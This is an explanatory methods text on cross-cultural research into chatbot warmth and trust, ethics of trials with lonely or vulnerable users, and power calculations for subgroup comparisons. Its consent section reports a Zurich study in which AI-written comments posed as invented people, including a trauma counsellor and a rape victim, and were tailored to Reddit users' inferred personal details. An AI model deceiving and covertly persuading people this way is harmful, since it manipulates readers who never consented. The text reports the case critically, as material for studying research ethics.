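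Students with an East Asian cultural background seem more open to chatbot company than students with a European one. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies with 1,659 participants in total. In the first, which surveyed 675 university students, those with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, relative to a human, more than those with a European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of somebody else bonding with a chatbot. Greater exposure to social chatbots in East Asia may contribute, but PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports that it did not fully account for the difference. Participants were predicting their reactions to hypothetical scenarios.

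An earlier survey asked about AI more generally. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Respondents rated how important it was to feel connected to an AI system and to control what it does:

| Mean importance, 1–5 (standard deviation) | European American | African American | Chinese |
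|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting with AI | 2.61 (1.16) | 3.13 (1.23) | 3.81 (0.89) |
| Controlling AI | 4.21 (0.93) | 4.08 (0.91) | 3.72 (0.91) |

Each person had read about one of six imagined systems, including a home manager and a detector of factory errors, so the ratings are weak evidence of how warm a chatbot should be.

A study of social media posts had similar results. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about one million discussions and found that Chinese users tended to see conversational agents as a source of enjoyment, while US users saw them more as tools. Perceived warmth was closely linked to positive emotion in both countries. Users in the two countries may therefore differ more in what they use assistants for than in whether they like warmth.

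As with the adolescents who preferred a relational chatbot, wanting a style doesn't show that it helps.

### When the same rating means different things

Comparing ratings between countries assumes that the same answer means the same thing in each. A questionnaire with this property has *measurement invariance*: two people who trust an assistant equally would, on average, give the same answers wherever they live. For one question in country c, we can write

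answer = a_c + b_c × trust + noise,

where a_c is the country's starting point and b_c is how steeply answers rise with real trust. If b is the same everywhere (metric invariance), researchers can compare the effects of warmth between countries. To compare average levels of trust, they need a to be the same as well (scalar invariance).

*Response-style bias* can break both conditions. Some people tend to agree with any statement, while others avoid the ends of a scale. In the next invented example, real trust is identical in three countries, at 3.5 with a neutral assistant and 4.0 with a warm one:

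| Invented data: trust rating, 1–5 | Neutral | Warm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: people answer as they feel | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Country B: people agree readily, adding 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | +0.5 |
| Country C: people stay near the middle, halving the distance from 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 | +0.25 |

Country B only appears to trust assistants more than country A, and warmth only appears to work half as well in country C. Randomising within each country solves the first problem, because the extra 0.6 in country B is in the averages of both groups being compared and cancels out. It doesn't solve the second problem, but dividing each effect by the standard deviation of answers in its own country would, as long as everyone in country C compresses their answers in the same way.

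If a scale has several questions, researchers can test for invariance by fitting the equation twice, once with the same a and b in every country and once with separate values, and checking whether the first fit is much worse. They can also reverse the wording of half the questions so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. Finally, they can add an outcome that isn't a rating, such as whether users accept a wrong answer.

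These habits are unlikely to explain all the differences that Ge and colleagues found. A habit of agreeing would have raised both ratings, but Chinese respondents rated connection higher and control lower. A preference for the middle of the scale would have pulled both ratings towards 3, but the Chinese average for connection was further from 3 than the European American one. The questions may still have meant something different in Chinese, and the researchers say their new measures need more validation.

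### Humanlike chatbots and trust

Randomised experiments can measure the effects of an assistant's style, but the ones in this section that compare countries or languages measured trust, engagement, reliance and quality of work, not wellbeing. They therefore can't show whether warmth is worse for lonely people in some countries than in others.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries first chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. On a scale from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (humanlike), its average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

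Response style could explain part of that gap, and a single question can't be tested for measurement invariance. The scales may also have prompted high answers. About 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not.

The second experiment randomised the chatbot's design among 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. The design varied on two factors, presentation and sociability. In the more humanlike presentation, the chatbot had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. Sociability combined warmth, empathy, relationship-building and adapting to the user's style.

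The version high on both factors raised the humanlike rating by 0.39 points and the number of messages people sent by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the version low on both. It did not change trust, measured by a game in which participants received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the AI. The points they sent were tripled, and the AI chose how many to return. The average amounts sent differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2. The game is weak evidence about overreliance because it measures whether people expect the AI to share its points, not whether they believe its answers.

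The results for individual countries are much less certain. According to the abstract, humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled, but the results section reports a significant rise in the humanlike rating only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust and willingness to use the chatbot again in Brazil but lowered both in Japan.

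Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe a backlash in Japan, where the effect appears to reverse. The decline came from the version with humanlike presentation and low sociability, so it isn't evidence that Japanese users dislike warmth. They may have been reacting to its slang, emojis and artificial delays.

The country-level analyses were also exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. Six countries, three versions and six outcomes make 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Showing that Brazil and Japan differ would require testing the two effects against each other. Because the chatbot wrote its replies live, it may also have followed its instructions more fully in some languages than in others.

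### Confident wording in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, came closest to separating the model's behavior from its readers' behavior. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and used sample answers to show the models how to include a phrase expressing confidence. Proficient speakers rated the phrases as weak, moderate or strong. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, like "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match how people hedge in each language.

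The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers | English | French | German | Japanese |
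|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Relied on by readers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Product of the two ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The English reliance rate is an average over all the bilingual groups, so the most useful comparison is between the same people's reliance in each language. Japanese bilinguals relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether its phrase was weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o's extra hedging in Japanese may therefore do little to protect readers.

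Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. That would explain the result for weak phrases, but not why people also relied more on strong ones. The choice of phrases could also have contributed to the results, because the researchers used phrases that the model had produced in each language and matched them by rated strength, rather than translating the English ones.

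The overreliance risk in the last row is calculated rather than observed. It multiplies the error rate on exam questions by the reliance rate on geography questions, which assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. It also ignores how often the model uses strong wording. In Mandarin, 80% of GPT-4o's answers were strongly worded and 18% of those were wrong, so about 14 answers in 100 were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5 in 100 in English. Part of this gap is because GPT-4o answered fewer questions correctly in Mandarin (76%) than in English (81%). All three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

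### Why a difference between countries isn't an effect of culture

Countries differ in language, income, age, experience with chatbots and how well a model works in the local language. A comparison of only two countries can't separate the effect of culture from the effects of these other factors.

Results can also differ between countries because the mix of users differs. In the invented trial, the average effect of warmth depends on the share of lonely users. If two countries had different shares, the average could differ even if lonely users responded the same way in both countries and other users did too.

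Adding countries to a study improves estimates of cultural differences, but slowly. Across ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of 0.52 between humanlike ratings and cultural distance from the United States (p = 0.127). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.16 to 0.87, because the correlation is calculated from ten countries, even though the study included 1,100 people.

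Ge and colleagues argue that people who see themselves as closely connected to their surroundings want more connection with AI. Their pilot study found that Chinese respondents, more than American ones, wanted the environment to influence the person. But the main study used different people and didn't repeat that question, so it can't show whether the people who hold this view also want more connection with AI. A stronger test would measure both in each person.

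Another approach is to compare people from different backgrounds who live in the same country, as Ju and Aral (2025) did in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*. They paired 1,258 people in the United States with GPT-4o agents to make adverts, and randomly set each agent high or low on each of five personality traits. They then compared participants by region of birth.

Ju and Aral report in their abstract that extraverted AI improved quality for Latin American workers and reduced it for East Asian ones. Their detailed results show that these effects were on different outcomes: ratings of text and likely clicks improved for Latin American workers, while ratings of images fell for East Asian workers. Agreeable AI lowered ratings of likely clicks for people from every region except East Asia. Ju and Aral treat agreeable AI as essentially sycophantic, but Han and colleagues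 found that prompting models to be agreeable had no significant effect on their tendency to conform.

These regional results are probably less certain than they look. Participants made nearly six adverts each on average, all with the same agent, but the statistical model for quality ratings treats one person's adverts as independent. Comparing three ratings with five traits in four regions also gives 60 chances of a significant result. People who have moved to the United States may not be typical of people in their birth countries, and the raters were all based in the United States.

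Researchers should report variation within a country beside any difference between countries. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, African Americans rated connection with AI about half a point higher than European Americans did, which is nearly half the gap of 1.2 points between European Americans and Chinese respondents. A useful summary is

η² = variation between group averages / total variation.

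Differences between cultural groups accounted for 17% of the variation in how much connection people wanted and 5% of the variation in how much control they wanted. The rest was between people in the same group, so a user's cultural group is a poor guide to how much of either that user wants.

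## Recruiting and protecting vulnerable participants

In the invented trial, warmth harms lonely users, so a cautious researcher might exclude lonely people to protect them. The trial would then harm fewer people, but nobody would learn that warmth is bad for lonely users, and a company could release the warm assistant to all of them. Studies often have the greatest need for data on the people they are most likely to harm. Medical researchers have argued about this conflict for decades, and most of the rules for handling it come from them.

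### What the rules require

The Belmont Report of 1979, written by a national commission, is the oldest US statement of principles still in wide use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces it in *Read the Belmont Report*. Its three principles are that researchers should respect people's choices and protect those who can't fully choose for themselves, that they should do good and avoid harm, and that they should share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The commission recognised a conflict within the second principle, because "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and learning it may put someone at risk.

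Researchers must show that involving a vulnerable group is appropriate. If a study is risky and offers no treatment, people with fewer burdens should take the risks first, unless the research directly concerns the vulnerable group's own condition. A trial of whether warmth harms lonely people fits this exception because it can't be done with anyone else, but a trial of whether warm replies are easier to read does not. Recruiting lonely people for the readability trial because they have time to chat would mean choosing them for their availability, which the commission condemned.

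In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule applies similar principles to federally funded research. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews studies in advance, must check that each study meets the rule's conditions. According to East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* (2021), researchers must select participants equitably, protect their privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data to keep participants safe. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires additional safeguards for people likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people.

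The rule's examples of vulnerable participants do not include lonely adults. According to McKendree University's *Vulnerable Populations*, the earlier version of the rule named mentally disabled people, but the revised one refers to impaired decision-making instead. The examples are people who may be unable to understand a study or to refuse to join it. A lonely adult may understand the consent form and still do badly with a warm assistant. An IRB that only checked the examples could therefore approve the hypothetical trial without special protection for lonely participants, the group that warmth harms.

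International guidance addresses the problem more directly. Guideline 15 of the 2016 guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) bases vulnerability on what puts particular people at risk, rather than labelling whole classes of people as vulnerable. It calls for specific protections, which can include allowing no more than minimal risk when a procedure offers participants no benefit. Under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on medical research, researchers should weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them. The declaration allows research with particularly vulnerable groups only if the research responds to their needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Both documents concern health research, so a company testing a chatbot's tone may not feel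 bound by them.

#### Consent when the hypothesis is secret

The Belmont Report requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for valid consent. Fully informing participants is difficult in a trial of assistant warmth, because telling lonely people that a friendly assistant might make them feel worse could change how they feel. The report allows incomplete disclosure only if the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and researchers have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully.

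Under these conditions, researchers could withhold the exact hypothesis and which assistant style each participant is assigned. They would have to disclose the risk of becoming attached to the assistant, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues has already shown that relationship-seeking by an assistant increases attachment. The consent form should state this risk and the date access will end.

Payment can make participation less voluntary. The Belmont Report warns that an ordinary inducement may become undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks of the study. That seems reasonable for a general sample, but in a trial of distressed people, a completion bonus would give someone who is getting worse a reason to stay. Paying for each session, with no penalty for leaving, avoids this.

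#### Minors

For research with children that poses no more than minimal risk, section 46.404 of the federal regulations (eCFR) requires provisions for obtaining the child's assent and a parent's or guardian's permission. HHS's *Subpart D* defines assent as affirmative agreement, so a teenager who doesn't object has not necessarily assented. Riskier studies must meet further conditions.

It is unclear whether using a warm chatbot for a month counts as minimal risk, which US rules define roughly as the risk of daily life or routine examinations. Many adolescents already talk to such chatbots, which suggests that it does. But common use doesn't show that the chatbots are safe, and the trial would require daily use by some adolescents who would otherwise rarely use one.

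Parental permission also affects who takes part. In the study by Kim, Xie and Yang, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one. If such families refuse permission more often, or the adolescents never ask for it, the trial will lose many of the people most attracted to a warm style. Researchers should still require permission, but they should report how many families refused and avoid presenting their sample as typical.

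### Is exclusion fair?

Excluding vulnerable people can be unfair to them, because they will use the product anyway, with less evidence about what it does to them. AMA's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* reports that the working group revising the declaration repeatedly heard from critics that excluding vulnerable people by default had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" and worsened inequities, especially for women, children and people from historically marginalised groups. According to the encyclopedia entry *Research Methodology*, ethics committees once treated fair selection mainly as protecting vulnerable groups from exploitation, but people excluded for their own protection began to ask for access to studies.

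Being studied is also a burden, though, and the people who bear it don't always benefit. PREPARED, a research-ethics project that followed the revision, argues that people in difficult situations shouldn't have to endure one researcher after another who only wants to extract information. A company could also use a trial with lonely people to find the style that makes them most attached to the assistant. Under the Common Rule, as reproduced by East Carolina University, IRBs should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as research risks, so this possibility would not count against the study.

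There are good arguments for both including and excluding vulnerable people, but the case for inclusion is stronger when a product is already on sale. Lonely people are already using warm assistants, and researchers can at least monitor them in a trial. IRBs also distinguish the risks of the research from those that participants would face anyway. Researchers could therefore recruit lonely people who already use a warm assistant and randomly switch half of them to a neutral one. Nobody would be exposed to a warm assistant they hadn't already chosen, but those who are switched may be distressed at losing a familiar companion.

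### What exclusion does to a result

Suppose screening for the invented trial removes three quarters of the lonely applicants. Of every 100 applicants, 5 lonely people and all 80 others remain, and the expected average effect of warmth becomes

(5 × (−7) + 80 × 3) / 85 = +2.4.

The average effect in the full population is +1.0, so warmth now looks more than twice as good, although nobody's response to it has changed.

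Screening also leaves too few lonely people to study. If the researchers still recruit 1,000 people, only about 59 will be lonely, or roughly 30 for each assistant. With a standard deviation of 20, an estimate of −7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +3, which includes both severe harm and a modest benefit. Without screening, each assistant would have about 100 lonely users, and the interval would be about −12.5 to −1.5.

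This calculation assumes that the lonely people who remain are typical of lonely people, but screening usually removes the worst affected. In the earlier version of the example, the effect is 13 − 2.5s, where s is the loneliness score. Suppose a quarter of the lonely users score 6, a quarter score 8 and half score 9, for an average of 8. If screening removes everyone who scores 8 or 9, the true effect among the remaining lonely users is only −2. The researchers could then honestly report that warmth does lonely people little harm, even though they hadn't studied the loneliest.

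### People who go missing without being excluded

Many vulnerable people never reach the screening stage. Kirk and colleagues recruited from Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants, and matched their sample to the UK census on age, gender and race. The sample may still differ from the population in rates of loneliness or mental illness. People in a crisis are unlikely to sign up for a month of weekday sessions. The researchers also excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks before randomisation. Such checks are a common way to improve data quality, but they may exclude depressed people at a higher rate, because poor concentration is a symptom of depression.

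People who do join may hide their symptoms, especially if they suspect that a high score will lose them a paid place. They then enter the trial as apparently healthy participants and miss the protection meant for them. If researchers have to exclude some people, they should pay everyone for completing the screening questionnaire and keep the cut-off private. It is better still to use the answers only to decide how much support each person gets, so that nobody loses a place by admitting to symptoms.

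#### Dropout

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 91.2% of the people who had at least one treatment session completed the final one, and dropout didn't differ between treatments. This is reassuring, but the results could still be biased if different kinds of people dropped out of each treatment.

Suppose 20% of lonely users leave each half of the invented trial. Those who leave the neutral assistant do so for unrelated reasons, such as a new job, so the average of those who stay is still 55. Those who leave the warm assistant are doing badly and would have scored 24 on average, while those who stay average 54. The true average with the warm style is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 54 = 48, but the researchers see only the 54, so they report an effect of −1 instead of −7, even though the dropout rates are identical.

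Researchers can look for this by comparing the last scores of people who left, separately for lonely and other users. The best protection is to keep measuring people after they stop using the assistant, unless they want to leave the study too.

### Two disputes over consent

Researchers could avoid recruitment problems by studying people who don't know they are taking part. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had done this. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments to measure how persuasive they were. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The researchers also tailored some comments to personal details, such as age and political views,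 that another model had inferred from a user's earlier posts.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that the experiment would be realistic only if people were unaware of it, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The moderators objected that members had come to the forum to talk to people and had not agreed to be experimented on. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the results.

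The need for realism addresses only the first of the Belmont Report's three conditions. When disclosure is incomplete, people normally agree to take part in research knowing that some of its features are secret, but the forum's members hadn't agreed to take part. The researchers also couldn't know who was reading. A comment from a supposed counsellor might amuse one reader but influence another who was in distress, and nobody had screened for distress or arranged to follow it up.

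The dispute over Koko, a peer-support service for mental health, was partly about the facts. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, but that the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped.

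Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived distressed people. Morris replied that users had opted in and that the messages disclosed the bot's involvement. If so, the charge of secrecy was largely mistaken, but critics still asked why no ethics committee had reviewed the test. Recipients can learn from a label that a bot helped write a message, but not that the company is comparing ratings, what the risks are, or how to decline and still get help.

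Companies often regard such tests as product development, and the Common Rule may not apply to tests without federal funding. But the Belmont Report states that any activity with an element of research should undergo review. A developer who randomly assigns users to a warm or neutral assistant to learn which is better is doing research in this sense, even if the law doesn't require review.

### A protocol for including lonely users

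Kirk and colleagues describe one set of safeguards. Bodies at the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute approved the research, and participants gave informed consent. They received educational resources in weekly debriefs. During off-boarding at the end, they learned the aims of the research and received resources on human-AI relationships. They could also press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation to end it and alert the researchers. Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed they had enjoyed the study.

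These results come from a general sample, so they don't establish that the same safeguards would be enough for vulnerable people. If nobody in a group of n people reports harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 1,996 people who received at least one session in the four-week trial, that limit is about 0.15%. If only 20 of them were severely depressed (an invented figure), the limit for that group would be about 15%. A harm button also depends on users recognising the harm, and someone who is becoming dependent on an assistant may feel that the assistant is the only thing helping.

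A trial that deliberately recruits lonely or distressed people needs more.

Studies should start with low exposure, perhaps with 20 people, short sessions and a mild style in the first stage. A milder style can create more attachment than an extreme one, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so researchers should also limit the time people spend with the assistant. Attachment can take weeks to grow, so researchers would learn little about it from a two-day first stage.

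Kirk and colleagues measured depression and anxiety before and after the month, using a four-question scale that doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts. In a vulnerable sample, researchers should measure symptoms every week and decide in advance which answers require action. For example, any sign of suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 could lead to a call the same day, and a rise of 5 points to a call within two days. Somebody has to read the answers as they arrive so that these calls happen on time.

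A trained person should make the follow-up calls and be able to refer participants to local services. The assistant can't do this because the trial is testing its behaviour. Regular calls may also make participants less lonely, so both groups in the trial need the same call schedule. As with Therabot, the results may not apply to people who use the assistant without human support.

*Write stopping rules for each group.* Suppose the invented trial plans to recruit 100 lonely users for each assistant and checks the results when 50 on each side have finished. The standard error of the difference between them is

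20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points.

The trial might take lonely users off the warm assistant if their average score is at least 6.6 points lower than that of lonely users with the neutral one. If warmth is harmless, this rule will still remove them 5% of the time. If warmth's true effect is −7 points, it will remove them 54% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 4 points catches that harm 77% of the time but raises the false alarm rate to 16%. The lower threshold may be worth it for people in serious distress, because missing a harm could be much worse than losing some data to a false alarm. A rule based on the average effect over all users would almost never stop the trial, because that effect is expected to be +1 point.

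An independent monitor with no stake in the outcome should see the results by group and by assistant, and have the power to stop the trial. The people running the trial shouldn't fill this role because they shouldn't know which assistant each participant has, and they usually want the trial to continue.

Studies should protect participants' right to leave. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, one of several measures of influence was a weekly task in which participants discussed their willingness to continue with the study. This task would be hard to justify if lonely participants discussed it with the assistant, because an attachment to it could affect whether they felt free to withdraw.

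Losing access to an assistant can be distressing, and how the parting happens may matter too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding assistant felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The trial last measured wellbeing at the final session, so its results don't cover the following weeks. A trial with lonely people should reduce the sessions gradually, explain in the debriefing what the assistant was designed to do, and contact participants again about a week and about a month after access ends.

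### Substitutes for vulnerable participants

Vignette studies can include lonely or anxious people at low risk, without exposing them to a long treatment. Participants read or imagine a conversation, as the adolescents did in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment. Vignettes suit questions about preferences and first impressions, but they can't show the effects of a month of use.

People who have recovered from depression or a crisis can describe what a warm reply would have meant to them at the time, and they can help design the consent form and safety procedures. But their memories may be inaccurate, and they differ from people who never recovered. If warmth prevents some people from recovering, a sample of recovered people will leave out those it harmed in this way.

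Studying existing chat logs doesn't expose anyone to further conversations with an assistant. The logs also include heavy users whom no trial would recruit. But the people in them may never have agreed to the research, and they weren't randomly assigned to an assistant style, a limitation shared by Yuan and colleagues' study of Replika users.

#### Simulated participants

Another option is to have a language model play the users. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied how novices and experts react when they learn that an AI has superhuman abilities. Most of its evidence comes from personas played by Google's Gemini, each with a written card giving its skill level and habits of thought. One novice in the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, was slow to adapt and put too much weight on early results.

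The researchers also ran an ethics-approved experiment in which 32 people played StarCraft II, which makes it possible to compare the personas with human players:

| Novices' mean ratings, 1–5 | Not told the AI was superhuman | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, personas | 1.85 | 3.65 |
| Fairness, humans | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Trust, personas | 2.45 | 4.50 |
| Trust, humans | 3.50 | 4.80 |

(The personas' figures combine novices and intermediate players.)

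Personas and humans both trusted the AI more after disclosure, but their fairness ratings moved in opposite directions. Chua and colleagues also report that the personas greatly exaggerated how toxic the AI's behaviour was. The human data are weak evidence too, because the 32 participants were split across three skill levels and three conditions, with fewer than four people per combination on average.

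The study did not check its most striking result for assistants against human data. When an AI acted as a personal assistant, disclosing its advanced abilities raised trust among novice and intermediate personas from 3.5 to 4.45 and lowered it among expert personas from 2.05 to 1.35. These results show only how Gemini portrays novices and experts. Some of the difference between the groups was built in, because the persona cards gave them different ways of thinking and the researchers discarded and regenerated runs in which a persona contradicted its card. Running thousands more personas would measure Gemini's portrayal more precisely but would not make it more like real users.

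Chua and colleagues rightly call the persona results preliminary and a source of hypotheses, so nobody should use them to estimate a conditional effect or to decide that an assistant is safe for a vulnerable group.

Simulated users are much better for testing the assistant itself. Kirk and colleagues used them to check whether users could override an assistant's style. Before a trial, researchers could send both assistants hundreds of simulated messages that hint at suicidal thoughts, and have clinicians check whether the replies ask about safety. If the warm assistant often fails to ask, the researchers can fix it before any lonely person uses it.

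## Planning and testing a comparison between named groups

After recruiting lonely users and measuring their loneliness, researchers still have to show that warmth affects these users differently from everyone else. A trial large enough to measure an average effect is often too small to detect that difference, so researchers should plan the comparison before recruiting anyone.

### A regression with an interaction

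The usual tool is a regression, an equation that predicts each user's outcome:

Y = a + bW + cG + d(W × G) + error.

In the invented trial, Y is a user's wellbeing score at the end. W is 1 for the warm style and 0 for the neutral one, and G is 1 for lonely users and 0 for others. The product W × G is 1 only for lonely users with the warm assistant. The error is everything else that makes users' scores differ.

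| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Mean score of other users with the neutral style | 65 |
| b | Effect of warmth on other users | +3 |
| c | Gap between lonely and other users with the neutral style | −10 |
| d | Effect of warmth on lonely users minus its effect on others | −10 |

The effect on lonely users is b + d, or −7. The interaction term is d, and loneliness moderates the effect only if d differs from zero.

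Researchers can easily mistake b, the effect of warmth when G is 0, for the average effect. A reader's comment on a blog post by Gelman (2023), *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, describes this mistake in a study of hospital safety. The coefficient for leadership was about +1 and its interaction with large hospitals about −1, which means an effect of about +1 in small hospitals and about zero in large ones. The study concluded instead that leadership mattered everywhere, but more in small hospitals. To make b the average effect, researchers can subtract the lonely share of users from G. In the invented trial, using G − 0.2 changes b to +1 and leaves d at −10.

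### "Significant in one group, not in the other"

If an effect is significant in only one group, it doesn't follow that the groups differ, as Gelman and Stern (2006) point out in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Researchers often take the shortcut of testing the effect separately in each group and drawing that conclusion.

Suppose warmth lowers scores by 5.6 points in one group and 2.6 in another, each with a standard error of 2 (invented figures). The p-values are 0.005 and 0.19, so only the first effect looks well supported. But the difference between them is 3.0 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.29, which is weak evidence that the effects differ. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) makes the same point with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2.

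Unequal groups make the shortcut even less reliable. In a trial of 1,600 people, 320 of them lonely, the estimate for lonely users has twice the standard error of the estimate for others. If warmth raised everyone's score by the same 3 points, about 56% of such trials would show a significant benefit among the others and no significant effect among lonely users.

The mistake is common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in leading journals and found 78 that correctly tested the difference between effects and 79 that instead compared whether each effect was significant. Medical trials have also often skipped the correct test, known as a formal interaction test. According to reviews cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, 27% of trials in 2005–2006 reported one. CONSORT 2010, a reporting guideline for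 trials, recommends the test.

### How many people the comparison needs

Let s be the standard deviation of scores within a group and N the total number of people, split equally between two assistants. Each assistant has N/2 users, so the variance of its mean score is 2s²/N. Subtracting one mean from the other adds their variances:

variance of the average effect = 4s²/N.

A group that makes up a share p of the sample has Np people, so the variance of its own effect is 4s²/(Np). The rest have N(1 − p) people. Comparing the two effects adds these variances:

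4s²/(Np) + 4s²/(N(1 − p)) = 4s²/(Np(1 − p)).

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four trials in five get there. Setting an effect δ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

N = 7.84 × 4s²/δ²

for an average effect. For a difference between groups, researchers divide this by p(1 − p).

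| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.2 SD | 784 |
| Difference of 0.2 SD, equal groups | 3,136 |
| Difference of 0.2 SD, one group 20% of the sample | 4,900 |
| Difference of 0.2 SD, one group 10% of the sample | 8,700 |

These figures are for a difference as large as the average effect, but the difference may well be smaller. Gelman gets "16 times" by assuming that it is half as large as the average effect. In that case, a trial with 80% power for the average effect has 10% power for the difference, and the few estimates that reach significance exaggerate the true difference more than threefold, on average. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a moderator that weakens an effect by 70%. If the original study needed 100 people, the study of the moderator needs 800.

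When a trait helps one group and harms another, the opposite effects partly cancel in the average but add up in the difference between groups. In the invented trial, that difference is 10 points, or 0.5 SD. If 20% of users are lonely, 784 people are enough to detect it, while detecting the average effect of 1 point would require about 12,500. Gelman's assumption suits traits that help or harm everyone to different degrees, but it would be far too pessimistic here. Researchers rarely know in advance which case they are in, so they should choose the smallest difference that would change a decision and recruit enough people to detect it.

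Trial plans sometimes calculate power for an average treatment effect when they intend to compare effects between groups. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* describes a trial of a male infertility treatment with about 860 participants. It claims enough power to detect a 10-point difference in treatment effects between two groups of patients, but its calculation is for a 10-point average effect. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is at least 4 × 0.5/√860, or 6.8 points, so the power is only about 31%.

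Power also depends on the group's share of the sample. If the researchers in the invented trial recruit 784 people expecting 20% to be lonely, but only 10% are, power falls from 80% to about 56%. They can avoid this by recruiting until each group reaches a fixed number.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Researchers can also oversample lonely users, which means recruiting a larger share of them than the population contains. For a given total sample size, the estimated difference between groups is most precise when the groups are the same size. With 1,600 participants, the standard error of that estimate is 2.0 points if half are lonely and 2.5 if a fifth are. The need to protect vulnerable participants may limit how much researchers can oversample.

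The plain average effect in such a sample would be −2, not the population's +1. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection corrects this. Each group's weight is its population share divided by its sample share, so lonely users get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and others get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average effect is +1 again, though its standard error rises from 1.0 to about 1.2. Oversampling therefore estimates the difference between groups more precisely, but the overall average slightly less precisely.

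Weights work only if researchers know how people got into the sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem using users' ratings of language model replies. They sampled rejected replies about twice as often as others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As they added more ratings, the bias remained but the 95% intervals narrowed, so the intervals missed the true value more often. People who answer an advert for lonely volunteers may likewise differ from other lonely people, and weighting them to 20% of the total corrects their share of the sample but not that difference.

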